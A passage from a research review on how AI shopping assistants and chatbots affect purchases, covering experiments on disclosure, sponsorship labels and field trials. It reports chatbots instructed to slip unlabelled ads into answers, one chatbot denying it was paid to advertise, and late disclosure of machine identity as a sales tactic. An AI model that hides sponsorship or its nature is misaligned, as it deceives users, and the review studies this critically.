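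People who wanted a recommendation matched to their unique preferences preferred a human, even for practical goals. They accepted a human recommender assisted by AI about as readily as one working alone. A chatbot that asks about the shopper's dog may weaken the belief that machines cannot take individual needs into account, but these experiments did not test this.

The eBook experiment shows that this resistance has limits. People read novels mainly for pleasure, yet most chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuading chatbot. The experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a human bookseller, so it doesn't contradict Longoni and Cian. A person might have persuaded more readers.

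### Products that are hard to evaluate

More recent experiments suggest that the difficulty of the choice also matters. According to Science Says' *When AI chatbots boost vs hurt sales*, a newsletter summary of research published in April 2026, Anggraini, Demoulin and De Kerviler ran four experiments with 1,339 people. Chatbot recommendations raised purchase intentions by 44.7% for products that are hard to evaluate, such as formal office trousers, which a buyer has to judge for fit, size and style.

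For products that are easy to evaluate, the chatbot's effect depended on how many the shop offered. A chatbot lowered purchase intentions when the shop had only a few vitamins, probably because a conversation takes longer than reading a short list. When there were more than ten multivitamins to choose from, the chatbot increased people's engagement with the shop, which raised their purchase intentions.

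These are stated intentions, which may not lead to purchases. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) studied personalised advertisements written by language models and delivered to real audiences. They found that survey ratings of an advertisement's appeal can differ from what people then do. The 44.7% is also a relative change.

If the pattern holds for purchases, shoppers who struggle to compare products would benefit from an honest assistant. But they also find it hard to notice biased advice, so shoppers could be most receptive to an assistant in some of the markets where its operator has the most to gain from misleading them.

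### Expertise and repeated use

Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Both groups estimated a man's weight and the chances of three events, including whether Tesla would deliver over 80,000 electric cars in 2016. The online participants relied more on an algorithm's advice than on a person's, while the professionals relied little on either.

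The online participants forecast the events more accurately than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm, because the professionals largely ignored it. When the advice came from a person, the two groups were about equally accurate. The professionals were also older and nearly all men, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

A bicycle enthusiast may therefore resist a chatbot's sales talk but also ignore its useful warning about a faulty brake. General skill with numbers or money offers less protection. In the weight experiment, people who were more comfortable with numbers relied more on the algorithm, and in the fund experiment, financial literacy did not reliably protect investors. A shopper probably needs to know about the specific product to resist a chatbot's advice, and resisting helps only when the advice is bad.

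Repeated use can raise or lower trust. Castelo and colleagues report that past experience with algorithms generally increases trust, and they cite film recommendations and smartphone directions as examples. The work on algorithm aversion shows that people lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes. Because many bad recommendations go unnoticed, regular customers could come to trust an assistant more without learning whether its advice was good.

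### Disclosing that the adviser is a machine

Telling people that they are talking to a machine can affect sales far more than research on algorithm appreciation suggests. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The customers were from a financial services company, according to the INFORMS announcement of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. When the chatbot did not reveal that it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones.

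When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a machine, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. If 20 of every 100 customers had bought from the undisclosed chatbot, about 4 would have bought from the disclosed one. Customers who knew that the caller was a machine were curt, ended the call sooner, and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to prejudice against machines, since the chatbot could evidently do the job.

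Differences between the experiments could explain why the word "algorithm" made people give advice more weight while the disclosure hurt sales over the phone. People in the weight experiment had agreed to receive a number that could help them win a prize. The customers had not asked for a call, and many people have learned to hang up on automated callers. Most shoppers who use an AI sales agent start the conversation themselves and know that it is a machine. The disclosure gives them little new information, so its effect on uninvited calls is weak evidence of how much they will buy.

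Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot hurt sales less if the disclosure came late or if the customer had previous experience with AI. Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a strategy for sellers. Customers then find out after much of the conversation is over, when the information is less useful for deciding how far to trust the caller.

A larger experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads, to randomly assign 11,000 drivers to different versions of a voice chatbot call. Revealing that the caller was a chatbot reduced response rates by about 11%, while human-like features such as interjections increased them.

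This is not a close replication, because the drivers were hearing about possible work, while the customers in the earlier study were deciding whether to spend money. The journal's manuscript number dates from 2022, so the calls probably took place before ChatGPT became widely known, and people's growing familiarity with chatbots is unlikely to explain the smaller effect. Neither experiment shows how the announcement would affect customers who now use chatbots every day.

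Labelling text as AI-written may have different effects at different stages of a purchase. *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (Holtz, 2026) discusses a long randomised trial by Choi and colleagues on an Asian website that sells cars. The researchers showed shoppers summaries of reviews, with or without a label saying that an AI had written them. The label increased engagement early on but reduced conversion later, compared with identical unlabelled summaries. People may enjoy an AI's help while browsing but hesitate to rely on it when buying a car.

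Holtz doubts that this pattern is general. The trial compared many versions of the summaries, which makes chance findings more likely, and the supposed paradox seems to rest on only a couple of those versions. Holtz also questions whether the statistical analysis properly accounted for related observations, such as those about the same car.

Operators can also make a chatbot seem more or less human without hiding what it is. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested this with 2,165 Americans and a simulated language model. Participants rated the information as more accurate when they received it as speech and text than as text alone. They also rated it as more accurate and less risky when the model called itself "I" instead of "the system", but in only one of the contexts tested. These cues may therefore increase trust, but the evidence for the pronoun alone is weak.

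### Disclosing that someone pays for the recommendation

A shopper may know that an assistant is a machine without knowing that someone pays for its recommendations. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied the disclosure of paid content using advertisements placed in a chatbot's answers. The work was later published as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025) and is the basis for Tang and Shin's warning about covert advertising.

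The researchers told participants that they were testing a chatbot's personality. Participants used it for everyday tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The system guessed their interests from their messages, randomly picked one of ten products related to the topic, and instructed the model to work it subtly into the answer. One version had no advertisements, one had unlabelled advertisements, and one had a small "Sponsored" link below the answer. Each version ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4o.

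The final sample was 179 people, about 30 in each of the six groups. In the groups shown advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook advertising links for sources, so an advertisement could make an answer seem better researched.

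People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than with none. They rated answers with labelled advertisements lower than those with unlabelled ones. Advertisements were less successful with GPT-3.5, which had difficulty removing them when asked. When asked directly about advertising, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive, including some who had just given the chatbot good ratings.

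About half of the people in the labelled groups did not notice the "Sponsored" link, and only four clicked on it. Roughly 18 asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. One participant complained that the chatbot had at first denied being paid to advertise. People who want to know who pays for a recommendation will naturally ask the chatbot, but the operator's system prompt can influence its answer. Tang and colleagues recommend putting advertising controls and explanations in the chat.

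Holtz points out that the small sample makes the study's null findings less convincing. With 30 people per group, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, such as 50% against 83%. Combining the two models gives about 60 people per group, but the difference still has to be about 24 percentage points. A label that changed the behaviour of ten people in a hundred would usually go undetected. Holtz discloses a paid part-time position at OpenAI, which sells advertising in ChatGPT, but the calculation supports the criticism.

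The study also measured opinions rather than purchases, so it cannot show how much a payment label reduces sales. The experiments with books and funds provide better evidence on choices. In those experiments, neither the label and warning nor disclosing the bank's interest significantly weakened the chatbot's influence.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed the same advertisement before, early in, late in or after the chatbot's answer in 258 conversations. People compared every pair of positions on six questions, once with a "Sponsored" label and once without, which produced 18,576 judgments. The label shifted their preference towards placing the advertisement at the end.

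People evidently reacted to the label, since it changed which layout they preferred. But Ai and colleagues asked people which advertisement they would click if they had to choose one, rather than observing real clicks. People also tended to dislike the positions that made advertisements easiest to see. A company that follows its users' preferences might therefore put labelled advertisements where fewer people will notice them.

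### Why a label may leave the choice unchanged

A label has no effect on people who don't see it, and about half of the participants in Tang and colleagues' labelled groups didn't see it. Other people, perhaps including some readers in the eBook experiment, see the label but believe that "Sponsored" refers only to a link or a picture and that the surrounding advice is independent.

Someone who understands the label may still have good reason to follow the advice. Suppose exactly one of two vacuum cleaners, A and B, suits a shopper, and that an honest assistant identifies it 80% of the time. Company A pays the operator, so in a share *s* of conversations the assistant recommends A regardless, and in the rest it gives honest advice. If the shopper has no initial preference, the chance that A is right after a recommendation of A is

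(0.8 + 0.2*s*) ÷ (1 + *s*).

The table also shows a shopper who initially gave A only a 30% chance, perhaps because a friend had recommended B.

| Share of conversations in which payment decides | Chance that A suits, with no initial preference | Chance that A suits, with an initial lean towards B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 63% |
| A quarter | 68% | 48% |
| Half | 60% | 39% |
| All | 50% | 30% |

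The shopper with no initial preference never has a reason to switch to B, because learning about the payment makes A less certain but gives no evidence for B. The shopper who leaned towards B should return to B if payment decides a quarter or more of the recommendations. A label can therefore redirect people who have some independent information without changing anyone else's choice.

A label could also lead a shopper to buy nothing instead of switching products. If the shopper with no initial preference buys only when at least 75% confident, honest advice leads to a sale, but advice that payment influences a quarter of the time does not. An experiment that forces everyone to choose A or B would miss this effect, so weak results for labels there don't prove that labels would be equally weak in a shop.

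Real labels are less informative than the one in this example, because they don't reveal *s*. "Sponsored" could mean that a company paid to appear among five equally good products, or that the operator told the model to criticise the other four. Someone who assumes the first when the second is true will discount the advice too little. To do better, they would have to compare the products themselves, which they wanted the assistant to do.

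Some arguments also remain valid whoever paid for them. If the assistant correctly says that product A runs for 40 minutes and the shopper needs 35, the sponsorship label gives no reason to doubt that A will last long enough. The shopper still needs to ask whether product B runs for 50. A disclosure might be more useful if it linked to a comparison that the sponsor had no part in, because that would give the shopper a reason to choose something else.

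### Conditions, effects and strength of evidence

| Condition | Effect on following a machine or buying from it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People have seen the machine make mistakes | Less reliance, even if it is more accurate than they are | Strong for forecasting; one quiz experiment points the same way for a language model |
| The alternative is another person's judgement | More reliance on the machine | Strong for numerical estimates, untested for a salesperson's advice |
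| The alternative is one's own judgement | A weaker preference for the machine | Moderate; one direct comparison by Logg and colleagues |
| The task seems to depend on feeling or intuition | Less willingness to seek or use a machine's advice | Moderate; large samples, but from before current chatbots |
| The product is mainly for pleasure | A preference for human recommendations | Moderate; several experiments by Longoni and Cian, but chatbots can still steer choices of novels |
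| The product is hard to evaluate | Higher purchase intentions with a chatbot | Limited; no actual purchases |
| The person is an expert | Less weight on advice from any source | Limited; the groups differed in more than expertise |
| A caller reveals at the start that it is a machine | Fewer purchases or responses | Strong on direction in two field experiments; the size ranges from about 11% to 80% |
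| A label says that an AI wrote a review summary | More early engagement, fewer later purchases | Weak; one trial with many comparisons |
| A label or warning says that someone pays | Lower ratings of the chatbot, but no clear change in choices | Moderate evidence against a large effect on forced choices; little evidence on whether people buy at all |

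## Randomised trials in working online shops

In most of the experiments described so far, people had to choose an option, often without spending their own money. Customers in a working shop pay for what they buy, give the decision only as much attention as they normally would, and can leave without buying anything. A shop that gives an AI assistant to a random group of customers can find out whether the assistant increases purchases, and later count how many products customers return. The sales-call trial by Luo and colleagues had the same strengths.

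In these trials, the company rather than the researchers controls what the assistant says, and it may keep the conversations private. In the eBook experiment, the researchers wrote the system prompt and could analyse every product description. A shop's assistant may also answer a question, recommend a product and praise it in the same reply, so these trials usually measure the combined effect of information and persuasion.

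### A chatbot where there had been no help

The cross-border retailer studied by Fang and colleagues tested seven uses of generative AI between September 2023 and June 2024. The use closest to an AI sales agent was a chatbot that answered questions before purchase. Its trial ran in September and October 2023 and included 44,614 customers who had asked for help with products that the platform itself sold. About two thirds got the chatbot, and the rest got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable.

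The retailer also tried human agents and a combination in which the chatbot passed unresolved questions to a human. The table shows averages calculated from the published estimates.

| Help before purchase | Conversion rate | Spending per customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | $1.69 |
| Human agents | 7.4% | $1.89 |
| Chatbot | 7.3% | $1.96 |
| Chatbot, then a human if needed | 7.8% | $2.11 |

The chatbot raised spending per customer by 27 cents, or 16.3%, compared with no help. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 28%. The conversion rate rose by 1.3 percentage points, or 22%. Buyers spent 4.5% less each, but this difference could be due to chance. Sales grew because more people bought, and there was no sign that the chatbot led buyers to place larger orders.

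The comparison group had no live help, so the 16.3% gain measures the value of having an assistant rather than how persuasive it was. Some customers may have given up because nobody answered a simple question about delivery, and the message may have annoyed others. Human agents raised the conversion rate by about 23% compared with no help, almost exactly as much as the chatbot did. Customers spent 3.7% more with the chatbot than with human agents, but the interval runs from about −6% to +14%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having someone to ask. But human agents can persuade as well as inform, so their similar results do not show whether persuasion or information made people buy.

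Fang and colleagues suggest 11.5% as a conservative minimum for the chatbot's effect, since the combination of chatbot and human agents outsold human agents alone by that much. This seems too high for a minimum, because the evidence for it is weak (*p* < 0.10) and the combination also included human help.

### Signs of information and signs of persuasion

Fang and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. The platform did not give them the chatbot's conversations, so they could not check how often the chatbot praised a product or pressed someone to buy.

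Their other trials provide some indirect evidence. In one with 4.8 million customers, the retailer added AI-written descriptions to product pages, and sales rose by 2.1%. On the English-language pages, sales rose by 6.5% for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words, but did not rise for products with longer descriptions. The difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05). This is consistent with the new text mainly supplying missing facts, because attractive wording should also have helped products that already had a full description.

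Another trial used AI to interpret search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish. Sales rose by 2.9%, although the AI wrote nothing for customers to read, so AI can evidently raise sales just by finding better matches. However, a chatbot has far more opportunity to persuade than a search tool.

Inexperienced buyers responded more strongly. The chatbot raised spending by 28% among customers who had spent less on the platform in the previous month, and by 7% among those who had spent more. Evidence for this difference is fairly weak for the chatbot (*p* = 0.06) but much stronger for the search tool and the product descriptions. Fang and colleagues suggest that inexperienced customers gain more from help because they find it harder to search and know less about the products. The persuasion knowledge model would also predict a larger effect on these customers, because people who have seen fewer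 of a shop's sales tactics should be easier to persuade.

The chatbot raised conversion by 30% for slow-selling products and by 10% for the best sellers, but this result is similarly ambiguous. Slow sellers probably have fewer reviews, which makes an honest answer more valuable but a misleading one harder to check.

Two of the paper's five authors worked as consultants for the retailer during the project, and a third was its employee. The retailer's managers chose which uses of AI to test, probably those they considered promising. Still, the paper reports a failure in which AI rewrote the titles of Google advertisements, clicks fell by 10%, and sales did not rise.

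More purchases on one platform do not necessarily mean more purchases overall. A customer who bought a vacuum cleaner after talking to the chatbot might otherwise have bought it a month later or from another shop. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

### An assistant beside a live salesperson

In livestream shopping, a host presents products on live video, often to thousands of viewers, and urges them to buy quickly. The host cannot answer everyone's questions, and viewers return many of the products they buy. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that answered viewers' questions in a private chat during the broadcast. The University of Miami (2025) identifies the platform as Alibaba, where one of the authors works.

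The trial ran from 19 to 24 February 2021, before shops had chatbots based on large language models. About half of the 132,199 customers could see the assistant. It followed their public comments and waved its hand when a customer seemed to need help. It could then explain a product, find a coupon or track an order.

Customers with access to the assistant placed 3.00% more orders, spent 10.95% more and returned 12.55% less of what they bought. All three estimates are imprecise. The interval for the increase in orders runs from just above zero to about 6%, and the interval for the fall in returns runs from about 3% to 21%. Customers did not click on significantly more products or put more in their carts, so the assistant probably helped them decide about products they had already found.

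The fall in returns would be hard to explain if the assistant had mainly pressured people into buying. It probably gave them facts the host had left out, which helped some to buy and others to avoid a mistake. Consistent with this, the increase in orders and the fall in returns were clearer for new products without sales records than for other products, but Wang and colleagues do not report a test of whether the two groups of products differed significantly.

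The assistant may also have worked by distracting people from the host. In a separate online experiment, 150 people watched a livestream video with or without scenes of the assistant. Those who saw the assistant felt better informed and less uncertain, but also more interrupted. An earlier paper on the assistant, *The Role of AI Assistants in Online Shopping Platforms* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023), found that people who interacted with it expressed less affection and positive emotion. Some customers may therefore have sent back less because they had calmed down before buying. The coupons could also have reduced returns, since people may be more content with a product they bought at a discount.

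The trial also shows that comparing users of an assistant with non-users, as Amazon does, can be misleading. Customers who opened the assistant themselves placed about 50% more orders than the comparison group, while those who had access but never used it placed about 8% fewer. The average effect of access was only 3%, so most of the gap between users and non-users must have existed already.

### Small effects and different sales styles

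AI sometimes raises sales only slightly. In a three-week test in March 2025, *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) added AI summaries of customer reviews to a large shop's product pages. Conversion rose by 0.5%, and the test used a significance threshold of 10% instead of the usual 5%. A summary gives customers information they could have found in the reviews, so it probably changes few decisions.

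AI livestream hosts have also sold little. In *AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared sales at a fashion shop on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, before and after the shop introduced AI hosts. UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school, summarises the results in *AI salespeople aren't better than humans …yet* (2025). Of 328 products, 72 had an AI host, 74 a human host and 182 none. Human hosts raised sales significantly, but AI hosts did barely better than no host. This part of the study was not randomised, so the shop may have given its human hosts products that were easier to sell.

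The researchers then ran a randomised trial of improvements to the AI hosts at a new online grocery shop. When the host could answer questions live, the number of products sold rose by 25% and revenue by 86%. A prize draw raised the number sold by 17% and revenue by 70%. Giving the hosts more human looks and voices helped less. Only live answers brought the AI hosts up to the level of human ones. A prize draw tells customers nothing about the groceries, so excitement seems to increase sales as well as information. The revenue gains are surprisingly large, however, because with live answers, revenue per product sold must have risen by about half, which is hard to explain by better answers alone.

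A test described in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* changed how soon an assistant recommends a product. The assistant belongs to Gorgias, a company that supplies software to online shops. It can either ask the shopper another question or recommend something. The older version let a language model judge whether the shopper was ready. The new version checks how many products in the shop fit the request. It divides each product's relevance score by the total for the *k* best matches, which gives shares *P*₁ to *P*ₖ, and then calculates

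*B* = −(*P*₁ log *P*₁ + … + *P*ₖ log *P*ₖ) ÷ log *k*.

*B* is 0 if a single product fits and 1 if all *k* products fit equally well. A request for "nails" has a high *B* in a shop that sells hundreds of nail products and a low *B* in a beauty shop that sells only a few. The assistant asks a question if *B* is above a threshold and otherwise recommends a product. Merchants can choose one of three thresholds, called "educational", "balanced" and "pushy".

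In a test with real customers, the new version asked more questions, had longer conversations and pushed products less than the old one. Conversion rose, but the increase was too small to be statistically significant. The test did not compare the three settings with each other, so it does not show whether a pushier assistant sells more.

Most Gorgias shoppers seem to want information at first. In a sample of one million opening messages from the first half of 2025, almost 70% asked about a product's details, use or availability. An assistant can answer such questions without trying to persuade anyone, although it could also use each answer to make a sales pitch.

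*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the most direct test of sales skill. The trial ran on 100 websites between May and September 2026 and tested Javo, a sales agent from Tannenbaum's own software company. The company had trained an open-weight model on 4.6 million commercial conversations, partly by teaching it to prefer replies that had led towards a sale over replies after which the customer hesitated or left. The trial randomly assigned most of its 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or to no agent. Both agents had the same chat window, product data and rules against false claims, and both introduced themselves as AI.

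The conversion rate among visitors who wrote to an agent was 21.6% higher in relative terms with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Javo asked about the customer's needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2. It also proposed a next step, such as adding the product to the cart, in 88% of conversations, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2. Buyers returned 4.0% of orders with Javo and 4.1% with no agent. On 20 sites with live staff, Javo and the staff each sold to about 11% of the people who wrote to them.

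If these results are right, how an agent talks affects whether people buy at all, even when the product data stay the same. But the revenue figures are difficult to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent and 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2, which would mean that GPT-5.2 reduced revenue per visitor by about 6% compared with no agent.

Only 8% of visitors wrote to either agent, and the rest saw the same pages. If Javo raised spending among the visitors who wrote by 21.6%, as it did their conversion rate, those visitors would have to account for nearly four fifths of all revenue to produce a 16.9% gap. Much larger orders could also explain the gap. Tannenbaum does not claim that the study was preregistered or its statistics independently reviewed, so the trial is weak evidence that sales training creates purchases.

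### Better matching or pressure

Suppose 1,000 customers ask a shop about its products. As in the chatbot trial, 60 would buy something without an assistant and 73 would with one. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| | No assistant | Better matching | Pressure, easy returns | Pressure, difficult returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 60 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Buyers who return the product | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
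| Return rate | 10% | 8% | 16% | 11% |
| Buyers who order again within six months | 24 | 30 | 22 | 22 |

Sales rise by 22% whether an assistant matches customers to products or pressures them to buy. The matching assistant finds something suitable for 13 more customers and prevents a few mistakes. The pressuring assistant talks 13 hesitant customers into buying, and about half of them regret it. If returning a product is easy, the pressure shows up as a higher return rate. If it is difficult, some unhappy buyers keep products they do not want, so the return rate looks almost normal and the shop would notice the problem only later, when fewer buyers bought again.

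In the chatbot trial, the return rate was 2.1% higher in relative terms with the chatbot than without it, with an interval from about −9% to +13%. This rules out an increase as large as the 64% in the example with easy returns, but not the 10% increase in the same example with difficult returns. The additional buyers made up only 18% of all buyers who had used the chatbot. If the other buyers behaved as usual, the additional buyers could have returned products about 75% more often than them, and the overall rate would still be within the interval.

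The share of ratings with four or five stars was 4.5% higher in relative terms with the chatbot, but the evidence is weak (*p* < 0.10), and only about a third of buyers left a rating. Satisfied and angry customers may also be more likely to leave ratings than those with mild regrets.

The fall in returns in the livestream trial is better evidence of useful information, because pressure should raise returns or at best leave them unchanged. But return rates also depend on a shop's rules. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang describe a trial with nearly one million customers in which an AI offered some of them a partial refund and let them keep the product. A shop with such a policy could record fewer returns even if its customers were no happier.

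A shop could distinguish matching from pressure more reliably by following both groups for several months. Repeat orders would show whether customers still trusted the shop, and total spending would show whether the assistant had led to extra purchases or only earlier ones. The shop could also offer to buy products back at full price after a few weeks, with free collection. The share of customers who kept their products would then be like the keep rate in the eBook experiment, but for products that people had paid for. Fang and colleagues had no data on repeat purchases, and Wang and colleagues measured orders for only five days.

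Even return rates, ratings and repeat purchases might not reveal that an assistant is steering customers towards the more profitable of two adequate products. A customer who bought the vacuum cleaner that earned the shop the most might keep it, give it five stars and return to buy bags for it. To detect steering, a shop would have to randomly vary which product its assistant promotes, then compare what customers paid and how well the products met the needs they had described.

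## Purchase records and consumer surveys

Few shops publish randomised trials of their AI assistants, but many record who used the assistant and what they bought. These records can cover millions of real purchases. However, customers choose whether to use the assistant, so those who do may already have differed from those who don't.

### Why an assistant's users buy more often

Suppose 10,000 people visit a shop whose AI assistant doesn't change anyone's decision. Of the serious shoppers, 30% buy something, compared with 5% of the casual browsers. The serious shoppers have more questions, so about 20% of them open the assistant, compared with about 7% of the casual browsers.

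| | Used the assistant | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious shoppers | 132 of 440 buy | 540 of 1,800 buy |
| Casual browsers | 28 of 560 buy | 360 of 7,200 buy |
| All visitors | 160 of 1,000 buy (16%) | 900 of 9,000 buy (10%) |

Shoppers who use the assistant are 60% more likely to buy than other shoppers, but the shop would sell just as much without it. People who choose to use something often differ from those who don't, which statisticians call selection.

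Amazon's figure of "over 60%" for its own assistant could arise in the same way. Amazon says it features the assistant on product pages as well as the homepage, so people who have already found a product get extra chances to open the assistant. People on long shopping trips also have more time both to ask a question and to buy something.

Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the assistant to bring in over $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales, which should mean sales that would not have happened without it. According to ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $10 billion in sales* (2025), the estimate takes into account a seven-day attribution window, which usually credits the assistant with purchases in the week after a conversation. In the example above, such a window would credit the assistant with all 160 of its users' purchases. Subtracting the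 100 purchases they would have made at the other visitors' rate leaves 60, even though the assistant caused none of the purchases. Amazon could measure incremental sales by withholding the assistant from a random group of customers, as the livestream trial did.

### Frequent customers of a travel platform

In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, between June and August 2025. They collaborated with Ctrip but report no funding or financial interest in the subject. About 1.9 million users, or 6.1%, had tried the platform's assistant by 10 July.

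People who used the assistant placed 4.0 orders on average, 62% more than the 2.5 placed by everyone else. They also spent 797 minutes on the platform, compared with 355, and made more than twice as many searches. Frequent customers see the assistant's icon more often, so they have more opportunities to try it.

The assistant is unlikely to account for the difference in orders, because only about a tenth of the people who had tried it appear in the chat records for this period. If their conversations had caused the whole difference, each of them would have had to place about 15 extra orders in nine weeks. Earlier conversations might have had some lasting effect, but it is much more likely that frequent travellers both book more and try more of the platform's features.

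Customers who alternated between the chat and ordinary hotel searches booked something in 43% of their shopping journeys, compared with 18% for those who only chatted. This does not show that combining the two leads to more bookings, because the customers who did both were probably more serious about travelling. Their journeys lasted much longer and included 150 hotel searches on average. Many customers seem to have used the assistant to explore a destination, since 42% of requests concerned attractions. They also usually chatted well before they ordered, which left plenty of time for other information to affect the booking.

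### What people look up after a chatbot names a brand

Scrunch AI runs a panel of volunteers in two English-speaking markets who allow it to record their web browsing and chatbot conversations. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, two of the company's employees, Iannelli and Ai (2026), used this panel to study what people do after a chatbot mentions a brand. They compared each person's behaviour in the seven days after the mention with their behaviour two, three and four weeks before it. They do not disclose the size of the panel, which the company considers commercially sensitive.

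Visits to a brand's own website rose by 2.4 percentage points after a chatbot mentioned the brand, but roughly four fifths of that rise came from something other than the mention. In the three days before the mention, visits were already 1.7 points above their usual level. Many people were existing customers who had asked about something like a Netflix download, and the chatbot had merely repeated the name. After subtracting the earlier rise and the change for rival brands, Iannelli and Ai found a remaining increase of about 0.5 points.

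They then looked only at recommendations to people who had not recently searched for the brand or visited its pages.

| Behaviour within seven days | Usual rate | Rate after a recommendation | Rise after a recommendation | Rise after a passing mention | Rise for unnamed rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 points | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
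| Opened a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 point | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

The last column covers similar brands that the chatbot could have named in the same answers but didn't. If people had simply been shopping for watches in general, interest in those brands should have risen too. It barely did, which is good evidence that people had a more specific reason to be interested in the named brand. That reason could still be something other than the chatbot. Someone might see a friend's Garmin watch, ask a chatbot about running watches and then look up Garmin regardless of its answer. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge that only a randomised experiment could rule this out.

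Selection can also make one chatbot look more persuasive than another. Brand searches rose by 6.6 points after ChatGPT's recommendations and 1.5 points after Gemini's, but the difference was not significant among people who used both. ChatGPT's users seem to be more active online in general. During a period when ChatGPT mentioned fantasy creatures too often, its users were about three times as likely as Gemini's to search for a creature the chatbot had named, even though the creatures were not products.

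### From the answer to the product page

A brand search does not show whether someone looked at the recommended product. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, November 2026) tracked people's visits to individual product pages at 20 large online retailers. The main data run from July to October 2026, and data from February to June served as a replication. People in the main group had not visited the retailer in the previous week and had not mentioned it in the conversation before the chatbot did.

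For every 100 answers that recommended a specific product at a named shop, 2.07 led to a visit to that product's page at the shop within a day. The figure was 0.02 in the same people's earlier weeks. Hardly anyone looks at one particular product in an ordinary week, so even a few visits amount to a hundredfold increase.

The more informative comparison covers only days when people opened a product page at the named shop. On 44% of those days, they viewed a product from their own chatbot answer. When Iannelli and Ai checked the same pages against an answer someone else had received that month to a similar request about the same shop and category, only 1.5% of days had a match. In the earlier data, the figures were 42% and 1.2%. The popularity of a shop's best sellers therefore cannot explain the result.

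A shopper's exact needs could still explain some of the matches. If only two vacuum cleaners are quiet, cordless and under $200, someone who wants all three might find the same model without a chatbot. But shoppers had named only 8% of the matched products earlier in the conversation, so most had not simply asked about a product they already had in mind. The study makes it likely that chatbots redirect people's attention towards the products they name. Iannelli and Ai propose testing this by randomly choosing which of several suitable products a chatbot recommends.

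Only about 2% of recommendations led to a recorded visit to the product at the named shop within a day, although some people may have used an app, gone to another shop or waited longer. When people did visit a shop after a recommendation, they looked at two or more products on 31% of visits, compared with 26% of their other visits. Neither panel study recorded purchases or separated paid recommendations from unpaid ones, so they cannot show whether sponsorship makes a chatbot's advice more or less effective.

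### Purchases after a click in ChatGPT

Kaiser and Schulze (2026), in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, analysed purchase records from 973 shopping websites with combined revenue of $20 billion from August 2024 to July 2025. About 50,000 purchases followed a click on a link in ChatGPT, and 164 million came through other channels. The market research company Grips Intelligence, which employs Kaiser, supplied the data and computing free of charge, but Kaiser and Schulze state that it had no role in the analysis.

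About 1.0% of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase, compared with 1.6% of all visits. The main analysis compared visits to the same website on the same type of device, over the last six months of the data. Visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, but this difference disappeared in several alternative analyses. Visitors from affiliate links, which appear on websites that are paid for sending customers, were 86% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, and visitors from social media ads were 53% less likely.

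On websites that sell complex products, such as vehicles or financial services, visitors who came from ChatGPT bought more often than those from unpaid search. This agrees with the survey experiments in which chatbots were most useful for products that are hard to evaluate. However, what counts as a sale varies between these websites, which could explain some of the difference.

Other companies have published very different figures. Kaiser and Schulze cite a case study of one website where 15.9% of visits from ChatGPT led to a purchase, compared with 1.8% of visits from unpaid search. They also cite an Adobe report in which visitors referred by AI were 9% less likely to buy than other visitors. One website may attract ChatGPT users who are unusually determined to buy, so the larger sample is more reliable for shops in general.

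ChatGPT's advice may have persuaded people despite the lower conversion rate in the large sample, because the records credit each sale to the last link a customer clicked. Someone who reads a recommendation, searches for the product on Google and buys it counts as a search customer. In *Straight to the Product*, 89% of visits after a recommendation showed no sign of a chatbot's link, and 54% followed a web search. Kaiser and Schulze may therefore have missed most of the sales ChatGPT influenced. Scrunch AI, which sells analyses of how chatbots affect shopping, benefits if retailers believe their own records miss this influence, but the point about the last click does not depend on its data.

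ChatGPT had no ads or affiliate payments during Kaiser and Schulze's study. The results describe visitors who followed unpaid recommendations, so they might not apply to an AI sales agent that earns money from the sale.

### How many people use AI to shop

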